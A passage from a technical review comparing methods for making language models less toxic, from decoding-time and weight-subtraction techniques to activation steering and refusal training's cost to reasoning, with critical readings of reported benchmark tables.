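Ordinary nucleus sampling would choose "liar" 22% of the time, while this method never chooses it. But the probability of "big" also falls, from 33% to 18%, only because the toxic copy gives it a slightly higher probability than the original does.

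In general, a token's probability becomes zero when

q / p ≥ (1 + α) / α.

At α = 1, this removes tokens that are at least twice as likely in the toxic copy. The threshold falls to 1.2 at α = 5 and 1.11 at α = 9. On 1,000 validation prompts, GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 17.2% at α = 1, 11.5% at α = 5 and 10.8% at α = 9. The small change in threshold between α = 5 and α = 9 may explain why toxicity fell only slightly between them. The perplexity of the output rose from 22.47 to 26.65 and then 29.59.

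### DetoxiGen's results and the missing capability tests

Niu and colleagues compared DetoxiGen with older methods on 10,000 nontoxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. All the methods in the table use GPT-2 Large, and the perplexities are for generated text.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
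| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 11.5% | 27.54 |

DetoxiGen has the lowest toxicity, and its perplexity is the closest to the original model's. However, the perplexities for GPT-2 and DExperts are identical to those in the 2021 DExperts paper, so Niu and colleagues probably copied the older results, which would have been scored with an earlier version of Perspective API. On the validation prompts, which they must have scored themselves, the unmodified GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 40.0%, not 52.0%. With 1,000 prompts, chance would rarely shift this figure by more than about 3 points.

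It is fairer to compare each method's proportional reduction from its own baseline. DetoxiGen lowered the toxicity probability by 71%, from 40.0% to 11.5%, and DExperts lowered it by 75%. DetoxiGen lowered expected maximum toxicity by 49%, compared with 40% for DExperts. Neither method is clearly ahead, but DExperts needs two fully fine-tuned models, while DetoxiGen trains only 128,000 parameters for GPT-2 Large, less than 0.02% of the model's size.

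The perplexity figures are a poor measure of lost ability. At α = 1, the output's perplexity was 22.47, lower than the unmodified model's 25.05 on the same prompts, probably because subtraction concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Perplexity on held-out text would not help either, since the zero probabilities would make it infinite, as they do with a blocklist. Tests of knowledge and reasoning could show whether the method harms the model's abilities, but Niu and colleagues report none.

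### The cost of a second pass

DetoxiGen needs almost no extra memory for weights, but it runs the model twice for every token. The two passes share the same frozen weights, so a server can process them in one batch, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), which combines the predictions of several models in a similar way, speeds up generation with speculative sampling, a technique that drafts tokens with less computation and then checks them.

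Niu and colleagues tried using a smaller toxic model to reduce computation, but found that a toxic copy of the same model usually worked best. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 43.2% to 12.4% with its own toxic copy, but only to 23.0% with a toxic GPT-2 Small. For Llama-2-70B, however, a toxic 7-billion-weight model and a toxic copy of the large model both lowered the probability from 27.6% to 15.7%. The smaller model added only about a tenth to the computation instead of doubling it, but the perplexity of the output was higher, at 29.68 against 26.55.

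*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no training. The model first generates several continuations of a prompt and checks each one for toxicity, insults, threats and so on. The method puts the worst example of each type in front of the prompt as a negative prefix, and the least toxic text as a positive one. At each step, it compares the attention activations that the prefixes produce, combines the differences into one vector, and subtracts that vector from the activations for the plain prompt.

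On toxic prompts, the prefix method lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 85.8% to 51.9%, but raised the perplexity of the output from 12.98 to 22.91. DExperts did better on both measures, with a toxicity probability of 45.6% and a perplexity of 14.84. The prefix method needs no training data or second model, but it has to process several extra versions of the prompt at every step.

### Subtraction in the weights

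Subtracting the toxic module from the weights avoids any extra cost during generation. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea with full fine-tuning. If θ is the original set of weights and θ_toxic is the set after training on toxic text, they define the task vector

τ = θ_toxic − θ

and use the weights θ − λτ, where λ sets how far to move in the opposite direction. Training lowered the model's loss on toxic text by moving along τ, so a step the other way should raise it.

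Researchers trained GPT-2 Large on comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, then sampled 1,000 continuations of the sentence "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them for toxicity with Detoxify. They tested values of λ, which sets how much of the module is subtracted, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose the largest value that kept held-out perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's.

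| GPT-2 Large | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Trained on nontoxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction reduced toxicity more than training on nontoxic comments did, and it raised perplexity less. Subtraction had an advantage, though, because the researchers could adjust its strength, λ, after training. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the toxic vector must matter, not just its size.

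The method worked less well on smaller models. Toxic continuations fell from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small. In image classification, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction removed less of a skill when fine-tuning had improved that skill only slightly. They warn that a behavior the model already shows strongly is harder to remove, because further training then gives a less clear direction to subtract. Subtraction may therefore be least effective for the most toxic models.

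### Reversing LoRA and IA3

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, applied the same idea to small modules. With full fine-tuning, one can reverse the change by reversing the sign of every number in τ. This does not work for LoRA, whose update is the product BA:

(−B)(−A) = BA.

Reversing the signs of both A and B leaves the model toxic, because (−B)(−A) = BA. The researchers therefore reverse only B, which gives (−B)A = −BA. When they tested reversing both, GPT-2 Large produced toxic text 34.3% of the time, the same rate as with the original toxic module.

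IA3 needs a different rule because it multiplies an activation h by a learned factor l. The change is therefore (l − 1)h, and to reverse it the new factor l′ must satisfy

l′ − 1 = −(l − 1), so l′ = 2 − l.

If toxic training raised a factor from 1 to 1.2, the reversed factor is 0.8. Changing the factor's sign instead would give −1.2, which flips the sign of the whole activation. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, perplexity rose from 16 to 844, and weaker versions with factors closer to zero did even more damage. Some of these broken models scored 0% for toxicity because they no longer produced recognizable English.

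### Small modules beside full fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues then repeated Ilharco and colleagues' experiment with full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8 and IA3. They used the same test sentence, classifier and perplexity limit. The original model produced toxic text 5.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 16.44.

| Method | Toxic text after toxic training | Perplexity after toxic training | λ | Toxic text after subtraction | Perplexity after subtraction |
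|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 16.46 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA | 34.3% | 17.00 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| IA3 | 20.5% | 17.33 | 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.92 |

Subtracting the LoRA module left one toxic sentence in 1,000 and used about half of the permitted rise in perplexity. Subtracting the full fine-tuning update left 20 in 1,000 and used nearly all of the permitted rise. This is one of the clearest results in favor of small modules. The weaker-learning hypothesis does not explain it, because LoRA had learned less toxicity than full fine-tuning, but subtracting it removed more.

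Zhang and colleagues suggest that small modules are less likely to disrupt unrelated abilities because they change fewer weights. Their results only partly support this. Toxic training with LoRA raised perplexity to 17.00, while full fine-tuning hardly changed it and did damage only when the researchers subtracted the resulting weight changes.

Adding the full-weight change raised log-loss on ordinary text by 0.001, while subtracting half of it raised log-loss by 0.030. With LoRA, adding the whole module raised log-loss by 0.034, while subtracting it raised log-loss by 0.014. These results don't match what would happen if the original weights were at a minimum of this loss. In that case, adding or subtracting a change would raise the loss equally, and subtracting half of it would raise the loss a quarter as much.

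A likely explanation is that full fine-tuning on toxic comments also taught the model something useful for predicting ordinary English. This benefit offset the damage during training, but subtraction removed it. The LoRA module seems to have contained less that was useful, which would make it safer to subtract.

The evidence comes from one run of each method, and the training settings differed. LoRA was trained for 10 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.0005, and full fine-tuning for 5 passes at 0.00001. Ilharco and colleagues' full-weight run left 0.8% toxic text, compared with 2.0% in the run that Zhang and colleagues report. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

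The toxicity test was also narrow. It used a single opening sentence, and Detoxify was trained on the same kind of comments as the toxic modules, so subtraction may partly remove whatever that classifier flags. Ilharco and colleagues tested their full-weight method on RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API and found similar trends, but the model still produced a good deal of toxic text on the hardest prompts.

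### Helpfulness after subtraction

Zhang and colleagues also tested subtraction on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained with LoRA to follow instructions. They collected toxic online comments and used ChatGPT to generate an instruction that each comment might answer, which produced 26,792 training pairs. Continuing to train Alpaca-LoRA on these pairs made it toxic. The researchers then calculated how this training had changed the LoRA module and subtracted 0.4 times that change from the original module, to reverse the toxic training without also reversing the instruction training.

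The test had 100 toxic instructions and 100 normal ones. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 10, and three of the researchers compared answers from the two models without being told which was which.

| Measure | Toxic instructions | Normal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers, before and after | 20%, 6% | 0%, 0% |
| Helpfulness, before and after | 6.85, 7.13 | 7.87, 7.63 |
| Detoxified model's answer preferred | 36% | 27% |
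| Tie | 40% | 42% |
| Original model's answer preferred | 24% | 31% |

On toxic instructions, the detoxified model was much less abusive and slightly more helpful. It sometimes refused to insult a person, which surprised the researchers because the training data contained no refusals. Subtracting a toxic module can apparently produce some of the behavior that refusal training aims for.

Both measures of helpfulness fell slightly, though the researchers conclude that performance on normal instructions did not suffer. 100 instructions are too few to rule out a modest loss. Chance could easily produce the difference between 27 and 31 preferences, or hide a real difference of 10. The researchers also did not test knowledge, mathematics or code.

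### Whether a toxic module contains only toxicity

The assumption behind subtraction is doubtful because training on toxic comments can strengthen other things along with the abuse. These include the ability to write grammatical sentences, which a model needs to write an insult, and the style and topics typical of online comments.

The nontoxic expert and toxic anti-expert in DExperts can both be trained on online comments, so taking the difference between them should cancel most of the comments' general style. Yi and colleagues tested a version with only the anti-expert, and it did worse than the full system, with a toxicity probability on toxic prompts of 62.6% instead of 45.6% and a perplexity of 17.85 instead of 14.84. DetoxiGen also lacks a nontoxic expert, so it may have the same weakness, although its results on nontoxic prompts were good.

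*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) describes a method that extracts the unwanted behavior from the weights of a toxic or untruthful module and subtracts only that part, without subtracting the module's general abilities. The paper reports better detoxification and truthfulness without harm to basic ability. However, when the calculation uses the full product BA instead of the two thin matrices, the result can have a high rank, and a small LoRA module may not be able to store it accurately.

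In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on toxic text with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and collected versions of the model that people had fine-tuned on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. Any part of the toxic update that these unrelated versions share is unlikely to be about toxicity.

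To find the shared part, they compare the output directions that each update can change. Let U₁ and U₂ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the outputs of two updates. Then

P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ and P₂ = U₂U₂ᵀ

each keep the part of a vector that lies within one update's directions and discard the rest. A direction that belongs to both updates passes through P₁P₂ unchanged, with an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction that belongs to only one of them shrinks or disappears. Since real updates never match perfectly, the researchers count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. They remove the shared directions from the toxic update and subtract what remains.

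The table compares this with subtracting the whole update. The toxicity columns show results on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and on RealToxicityPrompts. For the decomposed update, the two scores in each capability column come from separate runs, one with a module trained on ToxiGen and the other with one trained on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | MMLU | BBH (reasoning) | Average of four capability tests |
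|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
| Whole update subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Only the unshared part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 39.5, 39.7 | 37.8, 36.3 | 34.2, 34.7 |

Subtracting the whole update lowered average ability by 4.4 points and barely reduced toxicity on ToxiGen. Subtracting the update without the shared part lowered ability by only 1.2 to 1.7 points and left toxicity far lower on both tests. Damirchi and colleagues argue that the shared part had limited how strongly they could subtract the update before other abilities suffered.

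The number of comparison models also matters. As the researchers subtracted more, ability fell fastest when they had used only two chat versions of Llama 2 to find the shared part, and most slowly when they had used all the available versions. One would expect this if a toxic update contains a good deal of general ability and each additional model helps to identify more of it.

These results count against the simple form of the assumption, but how far it fails may depend on the module's size. Damirchi and colleagues trained at rank 256 on every linear layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues used rank 8 on only two attention matrices per layer and saw little increase in perplexity. A smaller module may have less capacity to learn anything besides toxicity. However, nobody has compared several ranks on the same model. The two studies also measured ability differently, so the smaller module could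 have done damage that did not show up in perplexity.

Removing only toxic directions still involves some tradeoff. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) identifies a set of toxic directions inside a model and removes them. It found that removing more directions lowered toxicity further but also reduced the model's capabilities.

Subtraction may also make a model worse at casual writing or at African American English. Ilharco and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues would probably have missed this, because they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which have little in common with the comments in their toxic training sets. Zhang and colleagues' published samples hint at such a change. The original GPT-2 continues the test sentence with a complaint to another member of an online forum, while the detoxified model continues it with a description of children's activities at an arts festival.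 Two samples are weak evidence, but measuring perplexity on nontoxic comments and tweets, as Xu and colleagues did for other methods, would show whether the model has become worse at informal writing.

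## Changing the output layer or internal features of a frozen model

Subtracting a module changes weights throughout a model, whereas other methods intervene at a single point, such as the output embeddings, one layer's activations or the prompt's vectors. Some need no training. Even such a small intervention can harm a model's abilities, because most of these methods have a strength setting, and turning it up eventually ruins the generated text.

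Several of them act on the model's last step. After the final layer, the model has an activation h, and it has an output embedding eᵥ for every token v in its vocabulary. The score of token v is

zᵥ = eᵥ · h,

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Changing either eᵥ or h changes which words the model prefers, while everything before that step stays the same.

### LM-Steer

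LM-Steer, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, introduced, trains one matrix W and replaces each output embedding with

e′ᵥ = eᵥ + εWeᵥ,

where ε is the strength. The new score can be rearranged:

e′ᵥ · h = eᵥ · (h + εWᵀh).

LM-Steer is therefore equivalent to applying the same linear map to the final activation h at every position. It can change how the model expresses the information in h, but not how the model processes the context to produce h.

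Training adjusts W to make positive texts more likely at strength ε and negative texts more likely at −ε, according to the researchers' poster, *LM-Steer*. Whatever the two sets of texts share should mostly cancel out, as with the two experts in DExperts. A user can then choose any strength without retraining. Han and colleagues report that the method detoxifies about as well as earlier controlled-generation methods, or better, and that it better balances detoxification with text quality.

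LM-Steer can train more parameters than LoRA. For activations of 4,096 numbers, an unrestricted W has 16.8 million entries, while LoRA at rank 8 on two attention matrices in each of 32 layers trains 4.2 million parameters. LM-Steer still takes little compute to train, mainly because it only computes gradients for the output step.

### UniDetox and a comparison on three models

The most useful test of LM-Steer comes from a paper about a rival method. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, use one model to write a small set of detoxifying texts and then train other models on it. The method has three steps:

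1. Fine-tune GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to get a toxic copy.
2. Generate 640 texts of up to 256 tokens, favoring tokens with a high value of log p − log q, where p is the original model's probability and q the toxic copy's. Exclude any token less than a tenth as likely as the original model's first choice.
3. Fine-tune the target model on these texts.

The argument for the second step builds on task vectors. If τ is the change in weights that made GPT-2 XL toxic, then for a small change

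log p(x) − log q(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p(x).

The right-hand side is large when training on text x would move the weights opposite to τ, so fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on such texts should resemble subtracting the toxic task vector. The derivation does not cover other models, because their weights do not correspond to GPT-2's. The evidence that the texts work on those models is purely experimental.

UniDetox fine-tunes all the weights on special data. Lu and colleagues write this third step as a gradient step on the whole parameter vector, with no added module. They compare UniDetox with three other methods. LM-Steer and a version of DExperts that uses only a toxic model both freeze the original model, while the other method subtracts a task vector from all the weights.

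The table shows the results on three models of about 7 billion weights. Toxicity probability comes from Perspective API scores on ToxiGen statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The last row is a control, in which the researchers trained on ordinary GPT-2 XL output.

| Method | OPT-6.7B toxicity | OPT-6.7B MMLU | Falcon-7B toxicity | Falcon-7B MMLU | LLaMA2-7B toxicity | LLaMA2-7B MMLU |
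|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 34.4% | 44% | 39.3% | 42% | 41.7% |
| LM-Steer | 61% | 30.8% | 19% | 34.8% | 19% | 40.8% |
| DExperts, toxic model only | 44% | 35.4% | 11% | 37.9% | 26% | 39.7% |
| Task vector subtracted | 44% | 30.7% | 37% | 29.9% | 42% | 41.0% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 13% | 30.2% | 17% | 34.0% | 14% | 36.3% |
| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 37% | 34.1% | 20% | 33.6% | 35% | 37.3% |
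| Ordinary GPT-2 XL text | 48% | 34.2% | 33% | 34.5% | 42% | 37.8% |

UniDetox detoxified OPT and LLaMA2 best, but not Falcon, although Lu and colleagues conclude that it did best on all three models. On Falcon, the DExperts variant left less toxicity and kept more of the model's knowledge. It also had a lower toxicity probability when they scored the text with Detoxify (30% against 33% for UniDetox).

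On LLaMA2, LM-Steer came within five points of UniDetox's toxicity and lost 0.9 points on MMLU, while UniDetox lost 5.5. Much of UniDetox's loss probably comes from training a stronger model repeatedly on a weaker one's writing, rather than simply from updating the weights. In a control run, training LLaMA2 on ordinary GPT-2 XL text lowered its MMLU score by 4.0 points without reducing toxicity. At a batch size of 8, UniDetox's 3,000 steps at the higher learning rate amount to about 37 passes through 640 texts, and earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues suggested that repeating documents is harmful. The toxicity comparison also depends on the classifier. When measured with Detoxify, LLaMA2's toxicity probability fell only from 58% to 47% with LM-Steer, but to 29% with UniDetox.

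The loss was greater on the chat version of LLaMA2. UniDetox lowered the model's MMLU score from 43.4% to 36.3% at the higher learning rate and to 34.6% at the lower one. The lower rate also made the model slightly more toxic. The other three methods kept the score between 43.2% and 43.8%.

UniDetox did better than LM-Steer on generated-text perplexity, at least partly because its output was more repetitive. At the higher learning rate, UniDetox lowered LLaMA2's perplexity from 8.56 to 7.70, while LM-Steer raised it to 10.18. But UniDetox also reduced the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.42 to 0.24, compared with 0.36 for LM-Steer.

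### One strength setting on different models

LM-Steer did poorly on OPT mostly because the steering was weak. When Lu and colleagues set the steering strength, ε, to a magnitude of 0.0011, the perplexity of OPT's output rose from about 17 to 52.35, while LLaMA2's rose only to 10.16. They therefore used 0.0011 for LLaMA2 and Falcon but 0.0002 for OPT, which stayed almost as toxic as before.

A value of ε means something different in each model. Each has its own W, and the typical sizes of W, the embeddings and the activations all vary, so the same number can be a slight adjustment in one model and a drastic one in another. Nor is OPT generally fragile. It tolerated the other two methods better than the models they were compared on:

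| Method and strength | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|
| LM-Steer, 0.0011 | OPT 52.35, LLaMA2 10.16 |
| DExperts variant, 1.8 | OPT 25.92, GPT-2 XL 69.27 |
| Task vector, 0.14 | OPT 25.81, LLaMA2 72.77, Falcon 275.51 |

For each model, the researchers set each competing method to the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity no more than 10% above the highest UniDetox had produced. This limit varied greatly between models. At the lower learning rate, UniDetox raised Falcon's perplexity from 10.69 to 31.61, so the three other methods were allowed similar increases and ended up between 28 and 33. On LLaMA2, they had to stop at about 10. The task vector failed to detoxify LLaMA2, but the limit allowed only a very weak subtraction.

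Falcon's perplexity jumped to 31.61 with the same texts, learning rate and number of steps that slightly lowered OPT's. This also weakens the claim that UniDetox needs no tuning for each model.

### Mixing in a second model's activations

Output-layer fusion adds information from another model to the final activation. Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, train a three-layer model on WildJailbreak, a safety dataset of about 262,000 examples. Both models read the prompt, and the system combines their final activations:

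h′ = αAh₂ + (1 − α)h₁.

Here h₁ comes from the large frozen model, h₂ comes from the small one, and A is a trained matrix that translates between their embedding spaces. The researchers set α to 0.1 and tested four models derived from LLaMA-2-7B on the 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts prompts most likely to produce toxic text.

| Model | Toxicity (0–100), before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
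|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat | 41.59, 41.07 | 4.62, 4.65 |
| GTL-Delta | 39.15, 38.56 | 5.64, 6.18 |
| Meditron (medicine) | 46.18, 46.17 | 5.20, 5.16 |
| Finance | 41.87, 38.59 | 7.05, 7.39 |

Only the finance model became noticeably less toxic. If scores for single continuations have a standard deviation of about 40 points, each average has a standard error of about 1.2, so the other three changes are too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Tian and colleagues argue that the output improved more than the scores indicate, and give two examples. In both, the detoxified model continues with the same phrase about an upcoming re-election, although one prompt is just a string of insults.

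The small effect on perplexity is weak evidence that the method preserves ability, because the method changed so little. A higher α might remove more toxicity but also reduce ability more, and the paper reports only one value. The method's three layers, at LLaMA-2's width, contain roughly 600 million weights, far more than a typical LoRA.

### Removing toxic directions from the final activation

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, change the final activation without training any weights. They first let the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and score the results with a classifier. They then remove each token in turn, and count it as toxic if its removal lowers the score by at least 0.5. For each toxic token y, they compute the direction in which a change to h would make that token more likely:

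g = ∇ₕ log p(y) = eᵧ − Σᵥ pᵥeᵥ.

This is the toxic token's embedding minus the average embedding the model expected. A singular value decomposition finds the 1,024 directions that best summarize these vectors. If P is the projection onto them, the model then uses

h′ = h − βPh

at every step, where β is the strength. The extra calculation takes about half a millisecond per token.

The researchers compare this with two methods that edit weights. DeTox removes toxic directions from the weights of several layers, and EigenShift edits a decomposition of the output layer. The table shows average toxicity, scored by Detoxify from 0 to 100, followed by perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

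| Method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-SFT | GPT-J-6B | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4, 7.71 | 39.3, 8.96 | 50.9, 13.35 | 54.3, 30.01 |
| Projection | 31.4, 9.19 | 25.9, 12.18 | 36.2, 15.31 | 53.9, 30.16 |
| DeTox | 34.8, 8.94 | 28.7, 10.52 | 42.3, 16.01 | 24.5, 33.46 |
| DeTox and projection | 29.7, 9.23 | 26.2, 10.76 | 34.0, 17.48 | 24.6, 34.19 |
| EigenShift | 34.6, 11.60 | 24.6, 13.21 | 44.8, 25.54 | 54.9, 30.02 |

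On GPT-J, the projection gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity than DeTox. On the two Mistral models, it left less toxicity but raised perplexity more, so those results do not show which method is better. On Mistral-7B-SFT, the projection alone and the gentler projection combined with DeTox reached almost the same toxicity, but the combination clearly did less damage to the model, with a perplexity of 10.76 compared with 12.18.

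The projection had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but there is a simpler explanation. GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 independent directions are all the directions there are. Ph is then equal to h, and with β = 0.1, the value they used for this model, the formula becomes

h′ = 0.9h.

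This shrinks every token's score by a tenth, which makes word choice slightly more random but doesn't make toxic words less likely relative to equally probable harmless ones. Fewer directions might have worked.

In the larger models, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the projection weakens a quarter of all directions. The researchers prove that it has no effect on an activation with no component in those directions, but real activations will rarely be like that. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rises, so the projection affects ordinary writing too.

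The projection hardly changed accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. Mistral-7B's average went from 69.6% to 70.0%, although its perplexity rose by 19%, and GPT-J's average stayed the same. EigenShift lowered both models' averages by about three points. The projection seems to preserve the abilities these tests measure, but they do not cover mathematics or code.

Mistral-7B's toxicity fell further, to 28.6, when a small classifier switched the projection on only right before a likely toxic token. Its perplexity was 8.58, also better than with the constant projection.

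### Changing only the prompt's vectors

TIDE, from Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leaves the whole model alone. It changes the vectors that represent the prompt, and does so afresh for every prompt. Let X be the matrix of these vectors and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation. The classifier provides no gradient, so the method estimates one by adding random noise U to X and seeing whether toxicity rises or falls:

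g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ.

The vector g shifts toward noise that raises toxicity and away from noise that lowers it. The method then takes a step of fixed length in the direction −g. It stops once the continuation scores below 0.5, or after 10 steps. The number of noisy copies, N, is 8 or 16. The altered vectors still decode to the original words, so the text of the prompt stays the same.

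The researchers compared TIDE with RAD, which uses a reward model to favor less toxic tokens during decoding. They ran RAD at six strengths, which gives a rare view of a method's full range. These are the results for Llama 3.1-8B on the same 1,199 difficult prompts, with toxicity taken as the worst of three continuations and then averaged:

| RAD strength | Toxicity | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
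| Original model | 0.572 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 0.425 | 3.65 |
| 50 | 0.240 | 4.47 |
| 75 | 0.194 | 5.19 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 6.07 |
| 300 | 0.098 | 17.03 |
| 500 | 0.078 | 30.02 |

The first step lowers toxicity by 0.147 and barely affects perplexity. Going from 100 to 300 lowers toxicity by another 0.069 but almost triples perplexity. Per unit of toxicity removed, the log-loss of the output rises about 70 times as much between 100 and 300 as in the first step. Testing RAD only at 10 would therefore understate how much toxicity it can remove, while testing it only at 300 would miss that it can remove some toxicity with little loss of fluency.

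Researchers can therefore rank two methods from a single result for each only if one method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Otherwise, they need a matched comparison, and the ranking holds only near the matched point because the two methods' curves can cross.

The next table makes such a comparison, using the RAD setting whose perplexity is closest to TIDE's. Each cell gives the Perspective API toxicity score and then perplexity, except in the last column, which gives the Detoxify toxicity score for the same continuations.

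| Model | Original | TIDE | RAD | Detoxify: TIDE, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572, 3.54 | 0.184, 5.21 | 0.194, 5.19 | 0.123, 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341, 4.28 | 0.144, 4.20 | 0.275, 4.41 | 0.091, 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547, 3.36 | 0.151, 4.57 | 0.206, 4.31 | 0.112, 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591, 4.13 | 0.156, 5.53 | 0.209, 5.50 | 0.114, 0.121 |

TIDE is clearly better on Qwen3 and roughly equal to RAD on Llama. On GPT-2 it also has a good lead of 0.053 by Perspective API scores, but those scores favor TIDE because it uses Perspective API during its search. By the scores of Detoxify, which the search does not use, the lead on GPT-2 is only 0.007.

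TIDE also needs far more computation. On Llama it averaged 3.15 steps with 17 continuations each, or about 54 continuations per prompt, and took 9 seconds compared with 1 second for RAD. A natural baseline is rejection sampling, which would generate equally many varied continuations and return the least toxic. Wang and colleagues tried this with four continuations, but Saglam and Kalogerias don't include it, so it is unclear how much of TIDE's benefit comes from following the estimated gradient and how much from trying many continuations.

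Perplexity is the only evidence on how TIDE affects the model's abilities. On BOLD's mostly harmless Wikipedia prompts, Llama's output had a perplexity of 3.77 with TIDE and 3.79 without it, so the method at least does not disturb ordinary text much.

### An untuned LoRA baseline

Unlike these comparisons, the one in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) includes LoRA, which the paper's training-free method appears to beat easily. The method averages the activations of toxic sentences at layer 16 of Llama2-7B and subtracts this average from every token's activation at that layer. Chytas and Singh tested it on rewriting toxic sentences from ParaDetox. ROUGE, like BLEU, measures how much wording two texts share.

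| Method | Toxicity (0–100) | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 71.60 | 73.15 |
| Examples in the prompt | 66.81 | 74.19 |
| LoRA | 49.94 | 57.32 |
| In-context vectors | 39.54 | 65.97 |
| Average toxic activation subtracted | 37.66 | 61.27 |

Poor training could explain why LoRA does worse than both activation methods. A different balance between toxicity and wording cannot, because LoRA is worse on both measures. Chytas and Singh say they fine-tuned the model on ParaDetox, but they give no rank, learning rate, choice of matrices or number of training steps, and do not mention a search for good values. The BLOOM experiments showed that LoRA can look weak simply because it uses a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning.

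The LoRA model's result is also surprising. ParaDetox's sentence pairs are exactly the data a model needs to learn this task, and He and colleagues' much smaller T5 model learned it well from them with a trained prefix. A LoRA model that still writes fairly toxic sentences after such training has probably learned too little. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of what LoRA can do, though it shows that subtracting one average vector can work surprisingly well for how little computation it takes.

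## Low-rank refusal training on reasoning models

Researchers found that refusal training by full fine-tuning made reasoning models much worse at reasoning. In 2025, a follow-up study reported that LoRA avoids nearly all of this loss, which is one of the strongest claims made for low-rank training.

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a sensitive test of lost ability.

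### The safety tax

The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Safety Tax*, and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J(θ) is the reasoning performance of a model with weights θ, and training changes the weights from θ₀ to θ, the tax is

J(θ₀) − J(θ),

or zero if performance does not fall.

Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model with 32 billion weights. Each run used one of two datasets and trained the model for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each refusal follows long reasoning about the request. The last column of the table shows how often an automatic classifier labeled the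 model's answers to 1,000 BeaverTails test questions as harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
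| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model more capable and much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On two other 32-billion-weight reasoning models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points.

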